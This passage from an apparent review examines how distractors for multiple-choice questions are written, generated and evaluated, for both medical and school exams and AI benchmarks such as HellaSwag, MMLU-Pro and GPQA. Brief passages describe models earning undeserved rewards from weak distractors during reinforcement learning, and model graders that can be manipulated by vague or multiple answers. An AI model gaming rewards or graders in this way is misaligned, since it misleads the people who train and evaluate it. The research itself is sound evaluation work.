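Other results are mixed. An earlier study at the same university, *Faculty development programs improve the quality of Multiple Choice Questions items' writing*, also found that items improved after a workshop, again without a control group. Teachers who attended three short workshops in Thailand liked them, but Karthikeyan and colleagues describe the effect on discrimination as significant in one place and not significant in another.

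Time is another constraint. The review cites a comparison of three ways of organising item writing. The most productive, a standing committee, needed 1.5 hours of staff time for each item it approved. At that rate, a 100-item exam takes 150 hours. Several of the reviewed studies suggest that teachers spend far less, and according to one, they put much more work into their lectures than into their test questions.

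Feedback may matter more than instruction. A teacher can mark exams for years without learning which wrong options students chose. That would explain why experience didn't help the physics instructors. *The impact of repeated item development training* describes workshops for medical teachers that included practice in estimating how difficult an item would be. After the second workshop, more of the teachers' predictions matched the results. Predicting how many students will get an item wrong is easier than predicting which wrong answer they will choose, but the same method would work for both. The writer notes beside each item which wrong option they expect to be most popular, then checks this against students' answers after the exam.

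### Foreseeing the errors of a model

Writers of AI benchmarks have the additional problem that they have never been language models, whereas teachers were once students and have met many others. Models' errors need not resemble students' errors, and they vary from one model to another. Song and Park found that a distractor that misleads one model may have no effect on another, so there may not be a typical model whose errors a writer could learn.

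The best evidence on whether people can pick distractors that work on models comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has 866 questions that test whether a model can answer as someone would have in a particular setting between 1831 and 1930. For example, one question asks how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the emergence of Western education in India, and the model has to answer as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The right answer, from the historian's book, credits Indians themselves, while one distractor, from a British government report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

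Each question has between three and seven distractors. The researchers wrote some by hand, took some from historical texts and had language models write others. They also marked certain distractors in advance as partly valid, and therefore the strongest. They measured how well the distractors worked in two ways, using the 346 questions that were hardest to score. In the first, a distractor wins if a model gives it a higher probability than the right answer. In the second, a model writes its own answer, and the distractor wins if another model, acting as judge, prefers it.

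| Type of distractor | Wins on probability | Wins against the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in advance as partly valid | 64% | 69% |
| Other distractors written by language models | 55% | 35% |
| Written by hand | 39% | 24% |
| Taken from another historical source | 37% | 20% |

The distractors the researchers had marked as strongest won about two-thirds of the time by both measures, far more often than the others. Underwood and colleagues take this as evidence that question designers can judge how difficult a distractor is.

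The probability column is better evidence than the judge's column. The judge worked from lists of reasons for rejecting an answer, and Underwood and colleagues concede that those lists may have understated the faults of the partly valid distractors. The judge's column also measures how good a distractor is as an answer, not how likely a model is to choose it.

Most of the partly valid distractors came from language models, so the researchers had recognised strong distractors more often than they had written them. The researchers' own distractors won less often than the models' on both measures. Style may explain some of the gap on probability. Models trained mostly on modern text tend to assign higher probability to modern phrasing than to real Victorian prose, which may favour a distractor written by a language model regardless of its content.

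The strongest distractors were also partly right, which supports the idea that strong distractors invite disputes. Underwood and colleagues could use them because their scoring allows degrees of correctness. In an ordinary multiple-choice test, some would be second correct answers.

### Choosing among finished options

Experts seem to do better when they only have to choose among existing distractors, as the Swiss panel and the *Chronologic* researchers did. According to Rogausch and colleagues, Swanson and colleagues (2008) concluded that committees can select distractors well enough without response statistics. Zoanetti and colleagues cite a study by Cizek and O'Day, which found that experts' choices can agree closely with the data. Zoanetti and colleagues also relied on experts to remove the weakest distractor from 11 items that nobody had yet answered.

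Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing the wrong distractors may barely change a test's reliability. When Raymond and colleagues simulated removing the least popular distractor from each licensing item, the reliability of the scores fell from 0.884 to 0.880. Removing a distractor at random lowered it only to 0.874. A committee may therefore preserve a test's reliability without any skill in choosing which distractors to remove. The popularity of the deleted options is a better measure of that skill, and the Swiss panel did well on it, with 2.3% against 5.3% for random deletion.

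Committees may also improve items by discussing them. Karthikeyan and colleagues report that the number of working distractors rose significantly after an Australian medical school introduced peer review along with other checks on its exams. This was another before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how much of the increase came from peer review.

Rogausch and colleagues therefore recommend that the author write down every plausible distractor that comes to mind and that a committee then choose the best ones. This makes use of what experts do well, but the committee can't choose the error that most students make if the author hasn't thought of it.

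## Producing distractors in large numbers

A committee can only choose among distractors that somebody has already written, and writing them by hand is slow. The most productive committee in Karthikeyan and colleagues' review needed an hour and a half of staff time for each approved item. GPQA cost $120,000, or about $220 for each of the 546 questions in its largest version. Exam boards need new items every year, mathematics practice websites need many on every topic, and AI developers need thousands for a benchmark and more for training. Checking often suffers. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets for AI and found that the makers of 23% reported no quality control.

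### Templates with error rules

In automatic item generation, a writer designs one item with blanks and a program fills them in. For the subtraction item, the blanks are the two numbers and each option has a formula. Suppose the top number has the larger tens digit and the smaller ones digit, so that the child has to borrow. Let *t* be the difference between the tens digits and *u* the difference between the ones digits:

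| What the child does | Formula | 43 − 27 | 85 − 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts correctly | 10*t* − *u* | 16 | 47 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 10*t* + *u* | 24 | 53 |
| Borrows without reducing the tens | 10*t* + 10 − *u* | 26 | 57 |
| Adds | sum of the two numbers | 70 | 123 |

The program has to skip stems in which *u* is 5, because two of the errors then give the same answer. That leaves 1,440 items from one template, each with three distractors that match known errors.

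A flaw in the template also appears 1,440 times. As with 43 − 27, the key is always the smallest option, and adding a distractor one below it would make it the second smallest every time. The program needs a longer list of errors, including some that give answers below the key, and has to vary which ones it uses.

Long lists of errors take a lot of work to write. For *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models*, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 444 descriptions of errors, such as confusing factors with multiples, for a language model to choose from. Many of their test items still had no matching error on the list. They also point out that few questions on real teaching websites come from templates.

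Outside mathematics, programs have usually looked for words that resemble the key. *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* (Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods. Some search large collections of text for words with similar grammar or frequency, and others use databases that sort concepts into categories. One automatically built dataset has the stem "the organs of respiratory system are", with "lungs" as the key and "ovaries", "intestines" and "kidneys" as distractors. All four are organs, but few students think the ovaries are used for breathing. A better distractor would be an organ that students associate with breathing, such as the heart, but a list of organs doesn't include those associations.

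### Crowd workers

Many benchmarks of common sense and elementary science come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. CommonsenseQA gave workers a concept from a database of everyday facts, along with three others related to it in the same way. A worker then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. Each question also got two more distractors, one from the database and one written by a worker. Three of the five options are therefore the right answer to one of the three questions, which makes it harder to spot the key without reading the stem.

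It is hard to write a question that separates things chosen for their resemblance. The earlier item "Who has blood and parents?" has the form this procedure produces. Blood banks, veins and capillaries contain blood, as people do, so the writer needed "who" and "parents" to single out the person, and "who" gave the answer away. In Balepur and colleagues' audit, nearly all CommonsenseQA items broke at least two writing rules. Having other crowd workers review the items may not help much, because in a study Balepur and colleagues cite, crowd workers disagreed with experts about item quality 25% of the time.

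### HellaSwag and filtering against a model

Rowan Zellers and colleagues built HellaSwag in 2019 by having one model write wrong answers and another reject the easy ones. Each item gives the beginning of a passage and asks for the most likely ending. The procedure has six steps:

1. Take passages from video captions and how-to articles, and keep the real ending of each as the key.
2. Have a language model write many other endings.
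3. Train a classifier on some of the items to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. Run the classifier on the remaining items and replace the machine-written endings that it easily recognises.
5. Divide the items again at random and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the classifier stops getting worse.
6. Have people check the items and keep those in which the real ending is clearly the best.

People answered more than 95% of the resulting items correctly, while the best model of the time got fewer than half right. But the filter makes items hard only for models like the classifier, a version of Google's BERT. In Balepur and colleagues' audit, ten newer models, some of them small, averaged 78%, and a classifier can now pick the correct answer to most items without reading the passage.

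The filter also favours endings that the classifier mistakes for the real one, and those as good as the real one are the easiest to mistake. Only step 6 protects against such endings. Balepur and colleagues' judges found more than one correct answer in 18% of the items, although these judges tend to flag too many. The average item also broke about eight of the 19 writing rules, often because of poor grammar.

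### Asking a language model

Language models can write distractors for any stem, without a template or a pool of workers. Feng and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on about 1,400 mathematics items for pupils aged 10 to 13, from the teaching website Eedi. They used 80% of the items as examples and training data. For the rest, they counted how many of the model's three distractors matched the three that people had written:

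| Method | Distractors matching the human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Show the model the three most similar items, with their distractors | 38.5% |
| Ask it to describe a likely mistake, then give the resulting answer | 30.4% |
| Have it choose from the 444 hand-written errors | 27.2% |
| Train it on existing items and their distractors | 25.3% |
| Train it to solve the problems, and use its wrong answers | 3.7% |

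The last row shows that a model's own mistakes are a poor source of distractors for students. After training, the model's wrong answers were either nearly right or unrelated to the question. The best method depends on already having similar items. When Feng and colleagues excluded examples on the same topic, the match fell from 38.5% to 26.4%.

Two graduate students with teaching experience also rated the distractors for 20 items from 1 to 5, without being told which were machine-written. For mathematical validity, meaning that some faulty reasoning could lead to the distractor, the model's distractors averaged 3.28 and the human-written ones 3.99. For plausibility to pupils, the averages were 2.68 and 3.72. Feng and colleagues concluded that models can write valid distractors but are worse at anticipating common errors. For the cube root of 216, for example, a model offered 648, which is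 216 times 3, and 2163, which is 216 with a 3 written after it. Each results from an identifiable mistake, but few pupils would make the second. The human-written distractors scored higher on both ratings, so the models' weakness was not limited to predicting pupils' errors.

Matching human-written distractors is also an imperfect goal, because some of them are only filler. One item asks for 0.6 as a fraction in its simplest form. Its writers offered 6/10, 60/100 and 1/6 as distractors, and the model offered 6/10, 5/3 and 6/5. The model matched only one of the three human-written distractors, 6/10, but 28% of pupils chose it and few chose the other two.

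The results look better outside mathematics, but the evidence is limited. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write distractors for questions in science, general knowledge and medicine, giving it similar items as examples. Between 15% and 24% of its distractors matched the originals. Also asking it to explain its choices changed this share by less than one percentage point on five of the six datasets. Six academics and doctors rated the model's distractors as slightly more misleading than the originals (3.51 against 3.28 out of 5), but they saw only 30 questions, and no test-takers answered the questions.

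### Generating many and ranking them

Rogausch and colleagues' advice to write down every plausible distractor and then choose the best suits a language model well. In *Improving Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions with Overgenerate-and-rank*, Scarlatos, Feng and colleagues (2024) had models write ten distractors per item and a separate model pick three. They trained this second model on pairs of distractors from the Eedi data, each labelled with the one more pupils had chosen. It identified the more popular distractor in 65.8% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and in 74.3% of pairs where the distractors' shares of pupils differed by more than 10 percentage points.

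The ranking worked, but it gained little over asking for only three distractors. With GPT-4, 32.3% of the three top-ranked distractors matched the human-written ones, compared with 18.3% of three picked at random from the ten. Asking GPT-4 for three distractors gave 31.1%, which is 1.2 points lower, or about ten distractors out of some 830. GPT-4 apparently listed its best distractors first, and most of the extra ones were worse.

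Two mathematics teachers then compared the top-ranked distractors with human-written ones for 20 items. They rated the human-written distractor higher in 62% of the pairs and the machine-written one in 22%. Scarlatos and colleagues had picked items on which none of the machine's distractors matched a human-written one. That may have put the machine at a disadvantage, because the human writers had already used the best errors. The teachers were no better than the ranking model at predicting which distractors pupils prefer. Their ranking correlated with pupils' choices at 0.27, and the model's at 0.30.

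### Learning from students' errors

These methods are weakest at identifying which errors are common, so later work has tried to teach models this directly. Fernandez, Scarlatos and colleagues (2024), in *DiVERT*, trained a small model to describe in words the error behind each distractor. On the Eedi items it outperformed methods that used the much larger GPT-4o, and mathematics educators judged its descriptions about as good as those written by people. Test writers can start from these descriptions when they write the reason that every distractor needs.

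*Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (2025) describes several other systems, including LOOKALIKE, which learns to prefer typical student errors. It also proposes fitting the distractors to a single student's misconceptions. That could help a tutor, but students who get different options are not taking quite the same test.

A language model can also help explain existing distractors. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), a model traced each wrong option back to the step that produces it, and a person checked the result. In an item about a rate, one distractor comes from inverting the fraction 4/25, another from getting the other side of the equation wrong, and a third from making both mistakes, so it couldn't be traced to a single step. Guttman and Schlesinger's method deliberately produces this pattern of single and combined mistakes.

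It is still unclear how well language models can predict which errors are popular. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) found that models had partial success in naming the most common wrong answer and found it much harder to name the least common one. A test writer needs the first skill to find good distractors and the second to recognise useless ones. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models simulated students of different abilities answering mathematics items. The simulated students' most popular wrong answer matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of items, depending on the model.

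Better models may not solve this. Most of the simulations in *Take Out Your Calculators* were more realistic when the model was weaker at mathematics, apparently because a model can't imitate someone struggling with a problem unless it has difficulty with the problem too. Using several models may not help either. When Zotos and colleagues had different models write distractors for the same items, the models' distractors resembled one another but mostly differed from the human-written ones. Several models are therefore a poor substitute for several teachers, and a writer who wants common errors still has to collect them from students.

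### One prompt or several steps

Tian, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation*, tested whether a more elaborate procedure produces better items from the same model. They had GPT-5 write five four-option items on each of 20 textbook passages of about 400 words, using a single short prompt. They also had it work in steps, planning what to ask, writing the items, checking them against a list and revising the ones that failed. A separate step shortened any option much longer than the others, which removes one of the most common cues to the right answer. Then 572 American adults each answered items on three passages.

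| | Single prompt | Several steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of correct answers | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| Discrimination (top quarter minus bottom quarter) | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Average correlation with the rest of the reader's score | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plausibility of distractors, rated by experts (1 to 4) | 2.63 | 3.17 |
| Clarity of writing, rated by experts (1 to 4) | 3.39 | 3.02 |

Discrimination more than doubled, but most of the increase comes from the items being harder. If 10% of readers get an item wrong, its discrimination can be at most 0.4, which happens when all of them are in the bottom quarter. If 21% get it wrong, the maximum is 0.84. Both sets of items reached a little less than half of their maximum. The correlation, which depends less on difficulty, differed by only 0.05.

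Better distractors probably made the items harder, since the experts found the distractors more plausible. Less clear wording may also have made the items harder, which isn't an improvement. The single prompt contained no advice on distractors, so one good paragraph of instructions might have narrowed the gap.

### Ninety drafts for a Swiss specialty exam

Machine-written items have also counted in a real exam. *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) describes the Swiss national exam in gynaecology and obstetrics, which 304 doctors sat at two stages of their training. The organisers refined a detailed prompt over several rounds and had GPT-4o draft 90 items.

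Half of the drafts failed the first screening. The most common reasons were that an item was too simple (27 drafts) or had structural faults such as cues and silly distractors (24). Another 12 had errors of fact, irrelevant content or unclear case descriptions, and seven duplicated other items. Some drafts had more than one fault. The 45 that passed went to a review board of about 15 specialists, who didn't know which items came from the model, and the board approved 23. The exam committee had decided to use no more than 12 in the first year, so it took the best 12 that covered the syllabus evenly.

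Eight experts wrote 25 items of their own in a workshop. The board approved 15 of them (60%), compared with 26% of the model's drafts. The rest of the exam came from a bank of older items.

| | From the model | New, from experts | From the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items analysed | 12 | 14 | 89 |
| Average share of correct answers | 84.7% | 73.5% | 69.4% |
| Average discrimination, earlier stage | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
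| Average discrimination, later stage | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Single-answer items with no functional distractor, later stage | 6 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 5 of 56 |

The model's items were easier and more often had no distractor chosen by at least 5% of candidates, though they separated strong from weak candidates about as well as the others. The first two findings partly overlap, since even good distractors often miss the 5% threshold on easy items. Weak distractors also make an item easy, and we can't tell from the exam data whether the distractors were weak or the questions were easy. Anschuetz and colleagues suggest that the model tends to choose well-known topics, which would make the questions themselves easy.

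The study also tested few items. The significance test for difficulty compared the scores of 304 candidates, so it shows that these 12 items were easier for doctors in general, but not that the model's next 12 would be. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, as they often do, the difference between groups of 12 and 14 items has a standard error of 8 points, and the gap was 11. Chance would also produce a difference as large as six out of 11 against two out of 11 nearly one time in five. The bank items are a demanding comparison, because experts had already revised any that did badly in earlier exams. However, the difference in difficulty is probably not due to chance, because Anschuetz and colleagues cite two studies of medical practice tests that also found AI-written items easier.

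Nobody recorded how long the model's drafts took to screen and revise, so the exam doesn't show whether they saved time. The organisers also had to steer the model towards neglected subjects, because broad prompts produced clusters of familiar topics, and it could not write usable items on sexual medicine. GPT-4o is two years old, and newer models might need less steering, but reviewing every draft would work just as well with them.

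### From four options to ten

AI developers have used language models to make old benchmarks harder. MMLU-Pro, published in 2024, dropped the MMLU questions that more than half of eight models could answer, added questions from other sources, and used GPT-4 to increase the number of options from four to ten. Experts then reviewed the results, helped by another model that looked for distractors that might be correct.

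In Balepur and colleagues' audit, models scored 16 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. By the earlier rough estimate, second correct answers account for about 6 of those points, and fewer lucky guesses account for about 4 more. By the guessing formula, a model with the average MMLU score of 79% knows 72% of the answers and would score about 75% with ten options. The rest of the drop could come from harder questions or stronger distractors, but the averages don't show how much each contributes.

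The judges also found implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro items, up from 7% in MMLU. The larger number of distractors could explain this increase by itself, as it could also explain the rise in second correct answers. With nine distractors as good as the original three, about 20% of items would have at least one implausible distractor (1 − 0.93³). Balepur and colleagues instead treat the increase as a new flaw that the repair introduced.

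Byun and Choi (2025), in *D-GEN*, replaced every distractor in MMLU. They trained a version of Meta's Llama on almost 100,000 existing items to write three distractors for a given question and answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 5 percentage points across 21 models, each tested with two kinds of prompt, and the models' ranking hardly changed (Kendall's τ was 0.94). The stable ranking is weaker evidence of good distractors than Byun and Choi take it to be, because the models' accuracy ranged from near chance to almost 80%, and even poor distractors would keep most of them in order. The method also has trouble when the key is "all of these", because the model has learned to write false options, and one false option makes the key false.

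### Repairs that trade one flaw for another

GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag with bad items filtered out. Filtering reduced the share of items with more than one correct answer from 18% to 4%, but grammatical mismatches became more common, as the earlier section on wording reported. The filter removed items without rewriting any, so no item's grammar got worse. The remaining items had more grammatical problems on average because the filter selected for other things. Test makers who filter for one flaw should therefore count other flaws before and after.

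MMLU-Redux corrects MMLU's answer keys and flags ambiguous questions, with almost no side effects. The judges found that its items broke 12% of the writing rules on average, the same as MMLU's, and average accuracy rose from 79% to 81%.

Rewriting is riskier. As described earlier, language models told to fix items from TruthfulQA introduced a new flaw in more than half of them. The judges found no flaws in only 26% to 32% of the rewritten items, but their own errors limit how high that figure can go. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of sound items on each of the 19 rules, a perfect item passes all of them only 38% of the time (0.95¹⁹). On student exams, the best single judge made false alarms at about twice that 5% rate. A program that keeps rewriting until the judges find nothing could therefore keep changing items that were already good.

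### Distractors in AI training

Developers also use multiple-choice items to train models by reinforcement learning. The model reasons its way to an answer, a program checks the chosen letter against the key, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the model reasons badly but picks the key anyway, the training reinforces the bad reasoning. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, give a formula for the chance of this happening when the reasoning is flawed:

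*P*(reward) = (1 − λ)*s* + λ/*n*

Here λ is the share of cases in which the model guesses at random among the *n* options. In the other cases it follows a preference, and *s* is the chance that it then chooses the key. Weak distractors raise *s* because the model can rule them out without understanding the question. With four options and λ = 0.5, the chance of an undeserved reward is 47.5% if *s* is 0.7 and 17.5% if *s* is 0.1.

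Guo and colleagues tested this by cutting MMLU-Pro items down to the key and one distractor, training two small models on them, and testing the models on ten-option items. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% after training with the weakest distractor, 46.7% with a random one and 47.0% with the strongest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2% in the same conditions. Weak distractors clearly made the training less effective. The models trained on them wrote shorter answers and soon got most of the training items right every time. But choosing the strongest distractor was hardly better than choosing one at random, and training on all ten options was better still, at 50.1% for Qwen and 58.6% for Llama.

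They then developed a way to replace weak distractors before training:

1. Have the model answer each item many times, and measure each distractor's strength as its share of the wrong answers.
2. Have a language model write a new distractor, and discard it if it means the same as the key.
3. Measure the new distractor's strength, and if it is stronger than the weakest existing one, swap them.
4. Repeat for seven rounds, then keep the set with the most working distractors and the fewest correct answers.

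This is distractor analysis with a model as the test-taker, so the same item can be answered as many times as the writer needs. The writer of a school test has to wait for a class to take it, but here the whole procedure took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training. The errors also come from the model that will be trained, so nobody has to guess which wrong answers it is likely to choose. Distractors generated by that model worked about as well as those from much larger models.

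Guo and colleagues trained the two models on about 10,000 medical exam items and compared their average accuracy on five medical benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original items | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Suitable items turned into short-answer questions | 40.9% | 50.9% |
| Items with replaced distractors | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Guo and colleagues report gains of more than three percentage points, but these include the effect of training on the original items. The new distractors added 1.7 points for Qwen2 and 2.5 for Llama. The gains over short-answer questions were 1.7 and 1.0 points, respectively. The new distractors had a larger effect on undeserved rewards, whose share fell from 26% to 11% in 200 responses checked by a language model and then by people.

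The procedure has the same weakness as HellaSwag's filter, because an option that the model prefers to the key may also be correct. In a check of 5,000 items, the program discarded 652 candidates, from 4.4% of the items, that meant the same as the key, such as "thiamine" where the key was "vitamin B1". The program compares each candidate only with the key, so it would miss an option that is correct but means something else, such as a second treatment that works equally well. The model would then get no reward in training for choosing that treatment, even if its reasoning was sound.

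## When to replace distractors with another format

Replacing weak distractors, whether by hand or with software, only helps if better wrong answers exist. Some questions have only one plausible wrong answer, or none. An item with two good distractors doesn't need a third, since three options usually work about as well as four. A writer who can't find two has to use the options differently or remove them.

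### "None of the above"

"None of the above" fits at the end of almost any list of options, and it stops students from realizing their answer is wrong when they don't see it listed. A child who works out 36 for 43 − 27 and doesn't find it among the options will probably choose "none of the above" and lose the mark.

When "none of the above" is the key, a child can get the mark for a wrong answer. If the other options are 24, 26 and 70, a child who miscalculates and gets a number that isn't listed can choose "none of the above" and be marked correct. Never making it the key doesn't help, because students would soon learn to ignore it.

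WiCkeD, a method by Elhady and colleagues, replaces a random option with "none of the above", so the new option is the correct answer in a quarter of four-option items. Across six benchmarks, this lowered the average accuracy of 18 models from 70.8% to 58.5%. Step-by-step reasoning hardly reduced the loss, which was 5.2 points with reasoning and 5.6 without on three versions of MMLU.

The method breaks best-answer items, as the earlier example about media convergence showed, because the second-best option becomes the best answer once the key is removed. Elhady and colleagues therefore leave such items unchanged. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* explains that these items can't be fixed because the test-taker would have to compare each option with every answer the writer might have listed. "None of the above" suits arithmetic and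 other subjects where an answer is either right or wrong.

Even there, "none of the above" partly tests whether people are willing to reject every other option. Elhady and colleagues cite research suggesting that students lose confidence and avoid it when it is correct. Models can avoid it too. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) replaced one option in each question with "none of the above". DeepSeek R1 70B chose it on only 58% of the questions where it was right, and on 6% of those where it was wrong.

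Printing "none of these" as an option also changes how models answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* deleted the answers to two of every five questions about a passage and told models that they could reply "none". Seven of the eight models with public weights still answered 87% to 100% of the questions that had no answer. With "none of these" printed in each item, all eleven models tested made this mistake less often, but ten of them also rejected more questions that did have an answer.

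### One list for several questions

Medical exams sometimes use extended matching, in which several questions share one list of options. The writer has fewer distractors to invent, as with the gap-filling exams and pooled benchmarks described earlier.

Pooled questions have to be related. In one check, researchers replaced every wrong option with the correct answer to a question about a different passage. Five models averaged 84% on these items, compared with 76% on the ordinary items and 60% on the pooled ones. Answers borrowed from unrelated questions are therefore worse distractors than the ones they replace.

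Van Wijk, van Blankenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying academic success and underperformance*, cite a study in which extended matching questions separated strong and weak students within an exam better than ordinary items did, but were worse at identifying students who did poorly across several exams. They suggest that a penalty for wrong answers on the ordinary items may have contributed.

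### Several right answers, or one verdict per option

In a select-all-that-apply item, the test-taker marks every correct option, so the writer can use true statements where a single-answer item would need distractors. Blind guessing on four options succeeds about 1 time in 16. But every option has to be plainly true or false, which rules out best-answer items, and scoring is harsh if credit requires judging every option correctly. Someone who judges each option correctly 90% of the time, independently, gets full credit on 66% of four-option items and only 35% of ten-option items.

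*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 select-all-that-apply questions, many of which ask which labels fit a text. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right set of options on 41.8% of them. It scored 73.9% on the Jaccard index, which gives partial credit by dividing the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that were either chosen or correct. The test writer's scoring rule can therefore affect the score more than the choice of model does.

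Most models chose too few options. When Xu and colleagues told three models how many answers were right, the models' average rate of exact matches rose from 33% to 54%, so much of the difficulty was in judging how many options to choose. In *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests whether models can choose the best explanation, allowing more than one answer lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 28 points. A writer who only wants to know whether students understand vernalisation has little reason to add this difficulty.

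Another format shows the stem with one option at a time and asks whether that option is right. The test-taker can't compare options, so picking the odd one out no longer works, and an item can have a single distractor. The format requires several judgements per question, and a guesser gets each one right half the time. When Xu and colleagues tried going through the options one by one, exact matches fell slightly, to 30.5%.

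### Answer matching

The writer can also drop the options. In answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on difficult competition mathematics, where a program can check free answers by fixed rules. They compared the program's results on each question with those of other scoring methods, using Scott's π, a measure of agreement on the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

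| How Qwen2.5-7B's answer was scored | Agreement with ground truth (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| A small model compares the free answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| A large model judges the free answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| True or false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option to which the model gives the highest probability, without seeing the list | 0.07 |

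Lucky guesses explain only part of the low π for multiple choice. The model's accuracy was about 52% with answer matching. If it had known those answers and guessed the rest among four options, π would have been about 0.75. Its accuracy was nearly the same in the true-or-false format, about 50%, but it often got different questions right.

In answer matching, a model answers in prose without seeing any options, and a second model checks the response against the reference answer. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, several of the matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to answer matching also changed the rankings of 17 models. For example, Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models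 write longer responses when they see options.

Removing the options works when the question's wording allows only one answer and the writer has decided in advance which responses to accept. "Which of the following treatments carries the lowest risk of recurrence?", for example, can't be asked without a list. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the multiple-choice questions they started with, mostly because those questions relied on the options to show what kind of answer was wanted. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. "What is the vernalisation of wheat?" can be asked without options, but the writer has to decide whether "a cold treatment" is enough.

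The grader must also be reliable. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the grader with a vague answer or several answers at once. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites studies in which model graders were biased, inconsistent or easy to manipulate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three model graders marked free-form answers to questions about the news, and their disagreements were concentrated in heavily paraphrased Russian and French answers. A test writer should have a person check a sample of the grades, especially when the wording of answers varies.

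### How many points the options are worth

Raman and colleagues compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. To separate the effect of the options from lucky guesses, they calculated

*E* = *A*(options) − [*A*(free) + (1 − *A*(free))/*m*]

*A*(options) and *A*(free) are the model's accuracies with and without the options, and *m* is the number of options. The part in square brackets is the guessing formula from the first section, with *A*(free) as the share of answers known. A positive *E* means the options raised the model's accuracy by more than blind guessing would.

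Almost every model scored higher when it could reason with the options in view, and those with more than about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 points. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally gained the most. Picking the option closest to their own answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which models needed the options to get a question right. The gaps may be somewhat inflated because a program strictly graded the answers written without options.

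*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports a similar gap for newer models on 2,576 medical questions. Average accuracy across twelve models was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without. Guessing among four options would raise 50.9% to about 63%, leaving 19 points unexplained. Grading errors probably account for little of this, since an expert agreed with 49 of the 50 grader verdicts they checked. But Nananukul and Kejriwal did not remove questions that depend on their options, so some of the 19 points probably reflect questions that have several reasonable answers without the options.

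Options also made small models look better. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. Pooling gave a similar result on a reading benchmark, where it lowered the strongest model's score by 3 points and the weakest model's by 24. But Raman and colleagues found the largest gaps among large models, so which models benefit most from options seems to depend on the models and benchmarks tested.

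Stronger distractors are only a partial remedy. When Raman and colleagues showed models the answer options without the questions, most did worse on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, after adjusting for chance. But reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models gained from MMLU's.

A better remedy is to have the model reason before it sees the options, then pick a letter immediately. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-answer performance when models answered this way. A program can still score the answers. This method doesn't work for models that always reason before answering, because they start reasoning again when they see the options.

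### Whether written answers rank students differently

Students usually score lower when they have to write the answer. *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education* (Sher, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found no significant difference between written and multiple-choice scores. Without one study, in which students did better on the written questions and the investigators had marked them by hand, written scores were 0.86 standard deviations lower. This result comes from two studies, but a drop of this size would matter for any pass mark, though it wouldn't change students' ranking if everyone's score fell equally.

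Students' ranking changes somewhat when short-answer questions replace multiple-choice ones. *A Comparison Between Written Assessment Methods* found correlations of 0.23 to 0.50 between the multiple-choice and short-answer scores of 481 final-year medical students across four subjects. Those correlations overstate the disagreement, because unreliable tests can't correlate strongly. If each test had a reliability of 0.6, the expected correlation would be at most 0.6 even if both measured the same knowledge.

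Van Wijk and colleagues compared how well multiple-choice items and questions answered in a few words track students' grades, using six exams at a Dutch medical school that mixed the two formats. Among 902 first-year students, the written score alone accounted for 61% to 67% of the variation in grade averages, and the multiple-choice score alone for 44% to 58%. Van Wijk and colleagues call these differences modest. The grade averages include these six exams, and written scores varied more than multiple-choice scores in most of them, which favours the written format. But most of the other exams in the averages were largely multiple choice, which favours that format.

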